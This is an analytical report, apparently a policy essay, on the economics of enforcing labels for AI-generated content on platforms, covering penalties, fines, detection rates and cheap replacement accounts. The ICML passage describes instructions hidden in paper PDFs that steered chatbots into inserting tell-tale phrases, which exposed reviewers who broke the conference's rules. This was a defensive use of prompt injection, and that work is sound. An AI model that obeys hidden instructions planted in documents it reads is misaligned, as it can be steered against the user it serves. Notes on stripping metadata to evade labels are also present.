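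A missing mark would suggest that content was not genuine if nearly all genuine content had one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter people from removing metadata, platforms would have to treat its absence as a reason for suspicion, which requires marks on human-made content as well as AI content. Some cameras and phones already add them, and by 2028 California's law will also put duties on device manufacturers. But today such a rule would cast suspicion on anyone who films an air strike with an old phone, and on genuine footage that has passed through a platform that strips metadata. Platforms would have to preserve metadata before they could reasonably treat its absence as suspicious.

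### Unmarked copies and the log behind them

Chinese law allows companies to supply copies without the visible label, and some charge for them. Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video service, puts a visible watermark on what free users make but not on what paying subscribers make, according to OCPL. Dramart, another ByteDance service, also offers unwatermarked videos, but explains the legal requirements to the user when it does. The law sets no price for unmarked copies, and the companies began selling them after noticing that professionals dislike watermarks.

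Many people who pay for a subscription to avoid visible watermarks have ordinary reasons. An artist may be happy to say that AI made a picture but not want a logo across it. Others will be the creators described in earlier sections who are tempted to hide their use of AI for commercial reasons, and who would lose more money from a visible mark than they would spend on a subscription.

The hidden label must stay in the paid copy, so a Chinese platform that reads metadata should still recognize the video as AI-generated even if the subscriber declares nothing. A free user's video would show its watermark even after several reposts, but the paid copy loses its only mark once somebody shares a version without metadata, and the system then depends on declarations or detectors.

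The law also requires the company to keep a log of unmarked copies for at least six months. The log is closer to the Danish employer's report than a mark is, because the company holds it and the uploader can't alter it. If police are investigating a fake news video, the log could connect it to a customer account even if the customer declared nothing.

But a Danish employer reports wages without being asked, while the log is useful only if an investigator requests it and knows which company to ask. The hidden label identifies the company and the item, but a copy that needs investigating may well have lost its metadata. The authorities would then have to approach companies one by one, hoping to match the video to something one of them generated. They would have to do this within six months, unless the company keeps its records longer than the law requires. The log also can't help a platform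 decide within seconds whether to label a post.

The log also covers only services that fall under Chinese rules. ByteDance's overseas service for its Seedance 2.0 video model supplies videos without a watermark by default. People in China can reach it through a VPN and post the videos at home, without paying for a subscription or leaving an entry in a log required by Chinese law.

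## Penalties for uploaders and for platforms

Detectors and metadata checks give uploaders little reason to be honest unless a penalty follows. The mildest common penalty is a smaller audience, and more severe ones are lost advertising income, account closure and fines. Some governments also punish platforms that leave AI content unlabelled, which makes the platforms stricter with their users, sometimes too strict.

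### Reduced reach, and a way to get it back

Until late 2026, Meta required users to declare realistic AI-generated video and audio but not still images, and warned on its help page only that there "may be penalties" for a missing label. On 2 December it extended the requirement to photorealistic images and set a specific penalty, which KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026) describes. If Meta detects a realistic AI post without a declaration, it stops recommending the post in Explore, Reels suggestions and Feed, though existing followers can still see it. Meta notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review.

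Meta doesn't reduce the reach of posts that carry a label. Some members of the Oversight Board (2026) wanted it to do so for AI content that could deceive people on important matters. That would protect more viewers from labelled fakes, but it would also lower f, the share of value that a post keeps under a label, for anyone who expected a declaration to reduce their post's reach.

The weak point of Meta's rule is the way back. Consider a creator who conceals AI use and plans to declare only if Meta notices. With probability 1 − β the post earns its full value v. With probability β the creator adds the label and earns f·v. On average, concealing first brings:

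(1 − β)v + βfv

A creator who declares at once gets f·v, where v is the value of an unlabelled post and f is the share of that value left after labelling. Concealing first brings (1 − β)(1 − f)v more, where β is the chance of detection. This gain is positive whenever a label reduces the post's value to the creator and detection is less than certain. The extra loss of trust from exposure matters little here, because most viewers see the same label whether the creator added it at upload or after a warning.

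The table shows what a post worth 1 earns when the chance of detection is 14 per cent and when it is 82 per cent, the shares of researchers' AI files that Instagram labelled in March and September 2026.

| Share of value kept under a label (f) | Declaring at once | Concealing first, β = 0.14 | Concealing first, β = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
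| 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

Better detection can only reduce the gain from concealing first, but a delay can remove it, because the creator loses viewers while Meta restricts the post and they may never come back. At a detection probability of 82 per cent, a creator with an f of 0.92 does better by declaring at once if the restriction would remove just 2 per cent of the post's labelled value. For a creator with an f of 0.3, the restriction would have to remove about half, and at a detection probability of 14 per cent even losing the whole audience wouldn't deter them.

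Late detection can also favour creators who hide their use of AI. If Meta notices a clip only after 80 per cent of its viewers have watched it, the creator has already gained most of the benefit of not labelling it, and labels it only for the remaining viewers. The penalty therefore works best when Meta checks posts at upload.

Instagram and Meta's editing app, Edits, check for signs of AI before a user posts. If they find any, they warn the user and can add the label automatically. This helps people who don't realize that a tool has used AI on their photograph. But users who tap the notice can see which signals triggered it and sometimes which tool added them. Someone who wants to conceal AI use could strip the metadata and try again until the notice disappears, without risking a penalty.

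### What the rule on repeat offences changes

Meta may also make profiles or Pages with multiple infractions ineligible for recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). *Instagram Cracks Down on Unlabeled AI Content* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this penalty can cover the whole profile, including posts that needed no label.

Suppose the third infraction triggers this loss. A creator can then be caught twice without triggering it, and the second catch comes on average after 2/β concealed posts. That is about 14 posts at a detection probability of 14 per cent and between two and three at 82 per cent. By concealing until the second catch, a creator with an f of 0.3 gains the equivalent of 8.6 full-value posts at the lower probability but only about a third of one post at the higher, so better detection matters far more once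 catches add up.

After two infractions, the creator must weigh the gain from concealing one more post against the risk to the whole profile. At 14 per cent detection and an f of 0.3, declaring is better if losing recommendations would cost more than 4.3 full-value posts. At 82 per cent detection, the threshold falls to 0.15 of a post. A creator who posts daily and finds most viewers through recommendations would lose much more than either amount, so the rule should lead established creators to declare after they have been caught a few times. It should have less effect on someone who can easily replace the account.

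All this assumes that a post still counts as an infraction after the creator labels it. If a late label cancels the infraction, a creator who corrects every post that Meta catches never reaches the third infraction, and concealing first remains the best policy. If it doesn't, honest mistakes also count, and a creator who misjudges three "minor edits" could find that Meta no longer recommends any of their posts.

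Treating first offences leniently makes sense because Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*), and a harsh first penalty would fall on photographers whose work Meta had wrongly flagged. Even under the lenient rule, an innocent photographer may prefer to lie. Most reviews should finish within a few days, according to a report that KBY Technologies cites, while adding the label restores eligibility without a reviewer. If a picture would lose 8 per cent of its value under a label but more than that while awaiting review, the photographer does better by declaring a genuine photograph to be AI-generated.

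According to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026), Rednote also restricts the reach of undeclared AI posts, and it offers a comparison because it adds the missing label itself. If the restriction permanently halved a creator's audience, creators with an f of 0.92 would declare once the detection probability passed 15 per cent, and those with an f of 0.3 once it passed 82 per cent. A lasting loss of reach can thus be a substantial penalty the first time a creator is caught, but it is also harder on people whom the detector has wrongly flagged.

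Neither platform's penalty does much to an uploader who intends to deceive. Even if Meta had restricted the fake Haifa video under the December rule, the page's 161,000 followers could still have watched it. It is also uncertain whether Meta will enforce the rule consistently. Harrison Dupré points out that the company has repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse, and that Meta staff have described its shift to automated moderation as a "mess", which Meta disputes.

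### Lost income

X's rule on AI war videos, from early March 2026, has a heavier first penalty. According to Nikita Bier's announcement, quoted in 404 Media (2026), users who post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing it lose their share of X's advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently after a second violation. They can still post the videos.

The penalty depends on what the account usually earns, not on what the video earns. If a label would make a fake worthless, the formula for the deterrent penalty implies that concealment is unprofitable when the detection probability β exceeds v/(v + p). If the video earns a normal day's income, p is 90 times v, and a β of just over 1 per cent is enough. If it goes viral and earns a month's income, p is only three times v, and X needs to catch more than one in four. The rule is therefore weakest against the most successful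 fakes. It is also weak against new accounts with little income to lose, although a permanent ban takes away anything they might have earned later.

According to LatestLY, X finds violations through Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate, or through metadata and other signals from AI tools. A Community Note requires somebody to recognize the fake, so β depends partly on how many knowledgeable people see the video. Notes can catch clips that lack metadata, but usually after the clips have spread.

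A week after the announcement, AI videos of captured American soldiers, a ruined Israeli city and burning US embassies were still circulating on X, according to *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*. One week is too short to judge a 90-day penalty. The report also doesn't separate accounts that earn money on X from those that don't, and some posters probably had no revenue to lose.

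### Closed accounts and deleted posts in China

Chinese regulators publish the largest numbers. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode, 2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls this the first major enforcement action disclosed since the labelling rules took effect in September 2025. It covered Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat. Li says the accounts were removed, but TechNode's "penalties" could include milder measures such as temporary suspension.

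Over the Lunar New Year holiday, the regulator deleted more than 708,000 items of AI-generated false content and other harmful material, according to Asia Business Daily's *98,000 Zimeiti Accounts Sanctioned En Masse*. At the end of April it began a four-month campaign against AI disinformation, content that harms minors, distortions of classic literature and low-grade output it called "digital swill" (Hunan provincial government, *China Launches Campaign to Rectify Improper AI Content Production*, 2026). Platforms in Shanghai alone removed more than 1.74 million posts and penalized over 4,200 accounts between late June and late July, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). By the start of September the national totals had reached 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful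 AI-Generated Content* (2026), a software-generated summary.

Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that leading social media platforms put visible labels on more than 220 million AI items in the first four months of the rules, or about 1.8 million a day. At that rate, the 543,000 items in the February announcement equal roughly seven hours of labelled posts. The number of unlabelled AI posts is unknown.

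The chance of getting caught is the number of concealed items that platforms or regulators found, divided by all concealed items. The Chinese figures include neither number. The 543,000 removals include fabricated stories and impersonation of public figures, some of which would have been illegal even with a label. The later campaigns covered violent and obscene material, so their totals are even less useful for measuring how labelling rules are enforced. Calculating the rate would also require the number of AI posts that had no label.

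Suppose all 543,000 were concealed AI posts from those same four months, which is a generous assumption. If labels covered 99 per cent of AI posts, about 2.2 million lacked one, and the authorities found 24 per cent of them. If labels covered 90 per cent, they found about 2 per cent. If labels covered half, as on TikTok in Europe, they found 0.25 per cent. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether the chance of detection is high enough to deter many tempted creators or so low that it would deter almost nobody.

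The rise from 543,000 items in February to 5.6 million in September doesn't show that concealment became riskier either. The second campaign ran longer and covered more offences, and AI content was growing fast. China produced more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). If concealed posts grow that quickly, punishments can rise every year while the chance of punishment falls.

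In the February action the authorities removed about 40 items for every account they penalized, and in Shanghai about 410. A few accounts may have posted enormous amounts, but more likely many people lost a post and received no other penalty. An uploader whose post is deleted loses the value of that post, which in the model is too little to deter concealment unless detection is very likely.

A separate Chinese campaign gives a better idea of routine enforcement. From May 2026, short-video platforms had to label staged stories as fiction. The targets included accounts posing as single fathers who delivered takeaway food with a baby in tow, according to the regulator's notice as carried by Webull. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures* (2026) dates the notice to 10 July. In two months, platforms removed or otherwise dealt with 241,000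 videos, acted against 21,000 accounts, and corrected missing or wrong labels about 1.275 million times. Corrections were about five times as common as action against videos. The rule covers fiction rather than AI, but the makers of these videos also had a reason to leave off the label, since viewers give a struggling father money and sympathy that they wouldn't give an actor.

Evading a label can cost much less than any of these penalties. Xinhua's reporters found tools that remove AI marks selling for 9.9 yuan, about $1.40. Experts told Xinhua that the penalties for breaking the labelling rules still needed to be made clearer, so a creator considering such a tool doesn't know what a violation would cost.

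### Fines

European law has the highest fines. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the fine for breaching the transparency duties can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million for an unlabelled deepfake. National authorities must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate. So they can't simply multiply a fine by 20 to make up for catching only one offender in twenty, as Becker's reasoning would suggest.

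New York's law on synthetic performers sets small, fixed penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Whether they deter concealment depends on the ad's value to the advertiser and the chance of detection. The drop in clicks on disclosed banner ads implies an f of about 0.69. If viewers who learn of the concealment discount the ad by a further fifth, and one violation in twenty is detected, a $1,000 fine deters concealment only for ads worth less than about $170 to the advertiser. If 60 per cent of violations are detected, it deters concealment for ads worth up to about $13,700.

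The real probability is probably closer to the lower figure, because there are no advance checks and the producer's knowledge has to be proved. Large advertisers may still comply, because they have lawyers and the embarrassment of a public violation could hurt a brand far more than a $1,000 penalty.

Both duties began only in the summer of 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge them by. Fines reported in Asia punished deception rather than a missing label. In September 2025, regulators in the Chinese city of Quanzhou fined a company 150,000 yuan (about $21,000) and confiscated its illegal gains, in a case about the use of AI to impersonate the retail entrepreneur Yu Donglai in unauthorized marketing. Confiscating the gains and adding a fine matches the formula for the deterrent penalty, which requires a fine on top of the profit. Douyin banned over 1,000 accounts for impersonating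 Yu, according to the OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025).

Authorities in Da Nang, Vietnam, fined a man 7.5 million dong, just under $300, for posting an AI-edited image of a festival's horse mascot on Facebook. OECD's *Vietnamese Man Fined for Sharing AI-Altered Misinformation Image on Facebook* (2026) lists misinformation and harm to social harmony as the grounds. A label might have protected him from the first charge, but probably not from the second, because the authorities also found the image offensive. Someone who expects such a fine gains less from declaring than the model assumes, and may even be worse off, because declaring identifies the picture as AI-made and its poster as the person responsible.

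### Certainty against severity

Doubling the probability of detection does more to deter an uploader from lying than doubling the penalty does, even if the uploader is indifferent to risk.

Suppose a post is worth 1, f is 0.3 and the further trust discount is a fifth. A creator who declares loses 0.7. If the platform catches 20 per cent of concealed posts and charges a penalty of 1, a creator who is caught loses 1.76, which is the penalty plus 0.76 from the label and the loss of trust. The expected loss from concealing is 0.35, so the creator conceals. Doubling the penalty raises this loss to 0.55, which is still too little. Doubling the detection probability raises it to 0.70, just enough to make the creator declare. Detection has more effect because it makes the label and the loss of trust more likely, as well as the penalty.

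Harsh penalties can also make punishment less certain, because the people who impose them want better proof. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to disclose their use of large language models and rejects papers that use them extensively without saying so. But because detectors can wrongly flag human writing, ICLR uses them only to pick out papers for closer checking, and it takes action only if a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist. An author who conceals heavy AI use but checks every reference will probably escape punishment.

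### Reviewers who had promised not to use AI

Another machine learning conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), combined a severe penalty with good evidence. Researchers review each other's papers for ICML, and many authors must review in return for submitting. For 2026, ICML published two policies on AI in advance. One banned large language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and the conference then assigned one to each of them. It also warned that reviewers who broke their policy could have their own papers rejected.

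To check on the reviewers under the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of every submission that people wouldn't see but AI would read. The instructions told the AI to include two phrases in its review, picked at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form was likely to submit the phrases without noticing them. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80 per cent of the time.

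Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the check caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews with the help of AI. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for the paper had broken the ban. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had triggered the check.

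The organisers don't say how many reviewers were under the ban, so the 506 can't be turned into a rate of cheating. The 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. If half of the reviews fell under the ban, about 2 per cent of those showed a violation. The true share must be higher, because anyone who rewrote the AI's answer or searched the PDF for hidden text could avoid detection. Agarwal and colleagues write that the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and may have caught only the most careless users.

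These reviewers had little excuse. The conference assigned the ban only to people who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine, though authors who wanted their own papers reviewed without AI had to accept the ban as reviewers. The rule was also clearer than terms like "realistic" or "meaningfully altered", apart from an exception for spelling checkers and search engines. Saving a few hours on a review was worth much less than a paper that may have taken months. If the paper was worth 100 times the hours saved, even a 1 per cent chance of getting caught should have been enough to deter them. Many may have expected no check, forgotten which policy applied to them, or doubted that the conference would really reject papers. The case shows that a severe penalty announced in advance doesn't stop everyone with a lot to lose, but it can't show that severe penalties fail, since nobody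 knows how many others the threat deterred.

The evidence was much stronger than a detector's score. The chance of picking any given pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer would almost never write both by accident. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. A platform whose detector wrongly flags one genuine post in a hundred couldn't reject anyone's work because of a flag.

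ICML could gather such evidence because it supplied the file that a cheating reviewer would give to the AI. YouTube can't plant a phrase in what people type into a video generator. The conference also knew every reviewer by name, held something they valued (a paper under review), and had only hundreds of cases to check by hand. Most uploaders of fake war videos have nothing comparable at stake with the platform. ICML's penalty also fell on every co-author of a rejected paper, including colleagues who had nothing to do with the review, which a platform would find hard to justify.

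### When the platform pays

Governments can usually find a platform even when they can't find the uploader. In India, a large platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through risks losing its legal protection against lawsuits. China uses administrative sanctions. In April 2026, its regulator announced action against three ByteDance services for failing to label AI content effectively: the video editor CapCut, the AI character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible, but mentions no fine.

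Those measures may achieve more than punishing 13,421 accounts, though they look milder. All three services make or edit content, so they should be adding the marks that platforms later read. Correcting one service therefore makes detection more likely for all its users. The company also can't reappear under a new name the next day. California's AI Transparency Act also targets the companies behind the generators. It sets civil penalties of $5,000 per violation for large AI companies, and each day counts as a separate violation.

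Checking whether a platform complies is also much easier than checking whether an uploader does. An inspector can post a few dozen marked AI files and count the labels, much as journalists and researchers have done. This directly measures the share of marked files the platform labels, which a count of deleted posts cannot do. But the test covers only files with marks, so a platform that passes may still miss most of the fakes from people who removed the marks.

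Liability also changes the platform's incentives. In Wu and colleagues' model, the platform stops punishing concealment once enforcement costs it money, but a legal sanction would give it a reason to continue. How strict it becomes depends on how much it loses from each kind of mistake.

Suppose a platform thinks there is a probability q that a post is AI-generated. If it leaves an AI post unlabelled, the law costs it D on average. If it labels a genuine post, it loses h, through complaints and annoyed users. It will label the post when:

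q > h / (h + D)

If missing a fake and wrongly labelling a real post are equally bad for the platform, it labels posts that are more likely than not to be AI-generated. If missing a fake is 99 times as bad, it labels every post with more than a 1 per cent chance of being AI-generated. India's rules push platforms towards the second case, because they attach a legal risk to missed fakes and give users no right of appeal against a wrong label, which keeps h (the harm to the platform from a wrong label) low.

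The word "knowingly" in the Indian rule limits this pressure, but how much depends on what detector score courts treat as knowledge. If 30 per cent is enough, a cautious platform will label every post that reaches it, whereas a platform can leave doubtful posts unlabelled if courts require a near-certain result.

Chinese platforms risk even less by over-labeling, because the measures provide a notice for content that is only "suspected" of being AI-generated. A platform that attaches this notice to a genuine drawing hasn't quite made a false statement. But the illustrator Shuixing still had to draw live on camera to answer one. The Beijing ruling that platforms must explain algorithmic removals discourages over-labeling, because it makes mistakes riskier for platforms.

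Too many labels also weaken the penalties on uploaders. Once viewers see labels on many genuine photographs, they will take them less seriously, and someone whose fake is labeled can plausibly claim it was a mistake. Creators who use AI lose little from a label that everybody ignores, so they have less reason to hide their use of AI. The compliance rate could even rise, though viewers would learn less from each label.

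American platforms have much less reason to over-label, because Section 230 protects them from liability for users' posts. X can therefore stop paying people who post undisclosed AI war videos and still leave the videos online. In the EU, platforms that only host content aren't subject to the AI Act's labelling duties, but the largest can be fined up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act if they don't reduce systemic risks. Because the duty to reduce those risks covers a platform's overall handling of deepfakes and not each post, the penalty for missing one fake is small, and the platform has less reason to label everything that looks doubtful.

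## What changes as generation gets cheaper

A penalty deters concealment only if somebody is likely to find the undeclared item, and cheaper generation produces more items to search. It also makes a lost account easier to replace, makes AI content more convincing, and puts a little AI into so much ordinary work that viewers learn little from a label. Easily replaced accounts help almost nobody but deceivers, while the other three changes also give ordinary creators less reason to declare.

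### More uploads, the same reviewers

The number of AI-generated items can grow quickly, as it has in music. In April 2025 the French streaming service Deezer received about 20,000 entirely AI-generated tracks a day, 18 per cent of its uploads, according to ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* (2026). A year later it received about 75,000, or 44 per cent. These figures imply that other uploads barely changed, from about 91,000 a day to 95,000, so the AI tracks came on top of human work. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), written for Deezer's newsroom, reports nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day by October 2026. They account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. A track costs so little to make that uploading it can be profitable without a real audience.

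Detectors can keep up with this growth because a platform can check twice as many uploads without a backlog by paying for more computing. Deezer's detector had found more than 42 million AI-generated tracks by August 2026. Human review can't expand this way, and platforms still need it for pictures and video, where detectors make too many mistakes to justify a penalty on their own.

Suppose a platform's reviewers can check one million undeclared items a day and always recognize AI. If uploaders post 10 million undeclared items a day, each has a 10 per cent chance of being checked. At 100 million, the chance is 1 per cent. The penalty needed to deter a deceiver, as a multiple of the gain, is the number of undeclared items divided by the number of checks, minus one. It therefore rises from 9 times the gain to 99 times. The table also includes two creators whose work keeps some value when labelled,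 and again assumes that viewers mark down an item by a further fifth if its concealment is exposed. Penalties are multiples of the item's unlabelled value.

| Undeclared items a day | Chance of a check | Deceiver (f = 0) | Creator with f = 0.3 | Creator with f = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 50% | 1 | 0.64 | None needed |
| 10 million | 10% | 9 | 6.2 | 0.54 |
| 100 million | 1% | 99 | 69 | 7.7 |

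The creator in the last column loses only 8 per cent of an item's value to a label and would declare without any threat of a penalty if reviewers checked half of all undeclared items. If they check only 1 per cent, the platform has to threaten that person with a penalty of almost eight times the item's value. Hiring more reviewers would be expensive. If a check takes ten minutes, a million checks a day already require about 21,000 full-time staff, and restoring the 10 per cent chance of a check at 100 million items would take more than 200,000.

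OCPL reports that people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, while one official campaign removed 960,000 items in two months, or about one for every 8,000 videos uploaded in that time. This ratio suggests how far enforcement would have to grow, though, like the other Chinese totals, it is not a detection probability.

Reviewers catch more concealed AI items if they check only what a detector flags, but then a surge in spam lowers everyone else's risk of being caught. Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day, 20 million of them AI-made. Its detector flags 80 per cent of concealed AI items and 1 per cent of human-made ones, reviewers check a million flags a day, and only a confirmed flag leads to a penalty. If creators declare 95 per cent of the AI items, there are 1.6 million flags, and a concealed item has a 50 per cent chance of being confirmed. A penalty of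 twice the item's value is then more than enough to make a creator with an f of 0.3 declare.

Suppose spam operators now add 10 million undeclared AI items a day. The number of flags rises to 9.6 million, reviewers can check only about one in ten, and the chance of detection drops to about 8 per cent. The penalty would have to be more than seven times the item's value for the same creator to declare, although neither the label nor the actual penalty has changed. If creators like this one stop declaring, they lengthen the review queue and reduce the chance of detection further.

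A photographer whose genuine picture a detector has flagged as AI-generated waits behind spammers in the appeals queue, because appealing takes them only one tap. The wait makes it more tempting for the photographer to falsely declare that the picture was made with AI.

Platforms have also responded to the volume by showing people less AI content, whoever posts it. Since 2 August 2026 Snapchat has not recommended wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that lets listeners remove them from search results. In the survey of 9,000 people in eight countries described in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 41 per cent of streaming users wanted to be able to filter out AI music. If that many used the switch, a tagged track would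 lose 41 per cent of its search audience, so f for search could be no higher than 0.59, even if the remaining listeners didn't mind the tag. Deezer uses its own detector to tag tracks, so its uploaders have no question to answer falsely, but on a platform that relies on declarations the same switch would reward people for answering No.

### Accounts that cost a few cents to replace

Closing an account is the heaviest penalty most platforms have. Suppose an account posts undeclared AI videos, earns $2 from each, and has a 5 per cent chance of detection each time. On average it publishes 19 videos and earns about $38 before the platform catches one. If the platform then closes the account, the owner will carry on as long as a replacement costs less than $38. The cost of the replacement is the owner's penalty, so the amount needed to deter them is 19 times the gain from one video, the same multiple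 as the deceiver's deterrent penalty at this detection probability.

Cheaper generation can make an account worth replacing. The owner makes 20 videos per account on average, including the one that gets caught. If each video costs $1.50 to make, the account makes a profit of only $8 over its lifetime, so a $10 replacement makes the business unprofitable. At five cents a video, the profit is $37, and the price of a replacement no longer deters the owner.

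In practice, a replacement account can cost far less than $10. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code from a text message, and sellers with large banks of SIM cards will pass this check for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these fees. In the year to July 2025, the average was 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn and 10 cents for X and Instagram. When $2 is at stake per post and a replacement costs 11 cents, a ban deters only if the platform catches about 95 per cent of posts.

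The average price was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, compared with 26 cents in the United States and 8 cents in Russia. At the Japanese price, catching 29 per cent of posts would be enough. But an operator can register a Facebook account in Russia and post about American politics, so strict rules in one country achieve little on their own.

An 11-cent verification buys an account with no followers, and platforms usually share advertising income only with accounts that have built an audience. Replacing an account therefore costs more for someone who depends on that income. But accounts with followers are also for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists a Chinese-language wholesaler offering TikTok accounts with a thousand followers and others that have already passed an identity check.

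Between January and April 2026, Rednote dealt with more than 800,000 AI-managed accounts, about 6,700 a day, and nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts, according to OCPL. Software writes and publishes these accounts' posts and produces comments, private messages and group chats to make them look like real users, according to *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules* (Li, 2026). In March, Rednote announced that it would permanently ban accounts run entirely by AI, while ordinary accounts with occasional violations would get a warning or reduced reach (TechNode, 2026). The count doesn't show how many operators there were, because someone who replaced a banned account ten times would be counted eleven times.

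A case in Shanghai gives a rough idea of how long such accounts last. Two people used AI to write false articles about car makers, including Xiaomi and Volvo, and published 700,000 posts through thousands of accounts, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026), a software-generated summary. If they had fewer than 10,000 accounts, each published more than 70 posts on average. If the platforms had caught 5 per cent of posts and closed the account every time, the average would have been about 20. The platforms therefore either caught a much smaller share of posts or didn't close the account every time. The two stopped when the police arrested them, a penalty that, unlike an account closure, they couldn't get around by registering again with a new SIM card.

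TikTok plans to judge accounts as a whole. In July 2026 it said it would test detection of accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* (黃, 2026) reports that in October the test was still a few weeks away, and that TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of the year. Most of those accounts may have had nothing to do with AI videos, but almost a million removals a day would be hard to explain if accounts were expensive.

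A ban still threatens established creators, who can't replace their channels for 11 cents. But harsher bans are a poor response to spam, because a spam operator loses only a few cents, while an illustrator banned by mistake loses followers gained over years.

### Better content, and fewer viewers who notice

The penalty needed to deter concealment is proportional to what an item earns without a label, so it rises as AI content improves. Suppose better tools double what a concealed fake earns and halve its chance of detection, from 20 to 10 per cent. The penalty needed then rises from 4 to 18 times what the fake originally earned. A fixed fine, like New York's $1,000 for an undisclosed synthetic performer, doesn't adjust to these changes. Meta's limit on reach partly does, because it takes away a share of whatever audience the post would have had.

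As AI quality improves, ordinary creators also lose more by declaring, even if viewers' opinion of AI stays the same, because fewer viewers would recognize the content as AI-made without a label. Suppose viewers value a picture at 1 if they think a human made it and at 0.6 if they know that AI did. If 80 per cent of viewers recognize an AI picture without a label, it earns 0.68 unlabelled and 0.6 labelled, so f is 0.88. If only 10 per cent recognize it, the unlabelled picture earns 0.96, the labelled one still earns 0.6, and f falls to 0.63. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the penalty needed to make the creator declare rises from 0.2 to 1.32.

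Listeners already seem to be near the second case. In a blind test for Deezer's 2025 survey, 97 per cent of people failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. In the 2026 survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October had at least one such track in theirs. If the survey respondents resembled these new subscribers, at least 31 per cent were wrong about their playlists.

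Creators would lose less by declaring AI use if people minded it less as they got used to it. The survey gives only weak support for this. The share of people who have used AI at least a few times rose by 12 percentage points in a year to 84 per cent, yet the share of Americans who consider it a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37 per cent. These are opinions about music, and people's clicks don't always match their survey answers. Platforms may not offset that loss either, since in Wu and colleagues' model a profit-seeking platform drops its penalty once AI content draws a large enough audience.

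### When most work involves some AI

The growth in text is easiest to measure. The detection company Pangram analysed more than a million posts that users of its browser extension saw on five sites between April and June 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that, among posts of more than 250 words, Pangram classified 41 per cent as fully AI-generated on LinkedIn, 31 per cent on Medium, 29 per cent on X, 13 per cent on Reddit and 10 per cent on Substack. 404 Media notes that the users had opted in to sharing their data, so the sample reflects the reading of people who care enough about AI text to install a detector.

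For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Pew Research Center ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was more than a third. That higher figure covers only pages with a publication date, which 10 to 15 per cent of pages have. It also includes both pages that AI wrote and pages that it substantially edited.

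TikTok's count of items labelled as AI-generated also rose, from 1.3 billion in November 2025 to more than 3 billion by the summer of 2026, a figure published by C2PA. That is roughly 7 million more items a day, though some of the rise probably comes from better automatic labelling. How useful a label is depends on where it appears. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, judged videos by eye in May 2026. It found low-quality AI content in 1.3 per cent of featured fashion videos but in 97 of 100 videos under the tag #cartoonkids. On that tag page, a mark on the three human-made videos would be more useful than one on the other 97.

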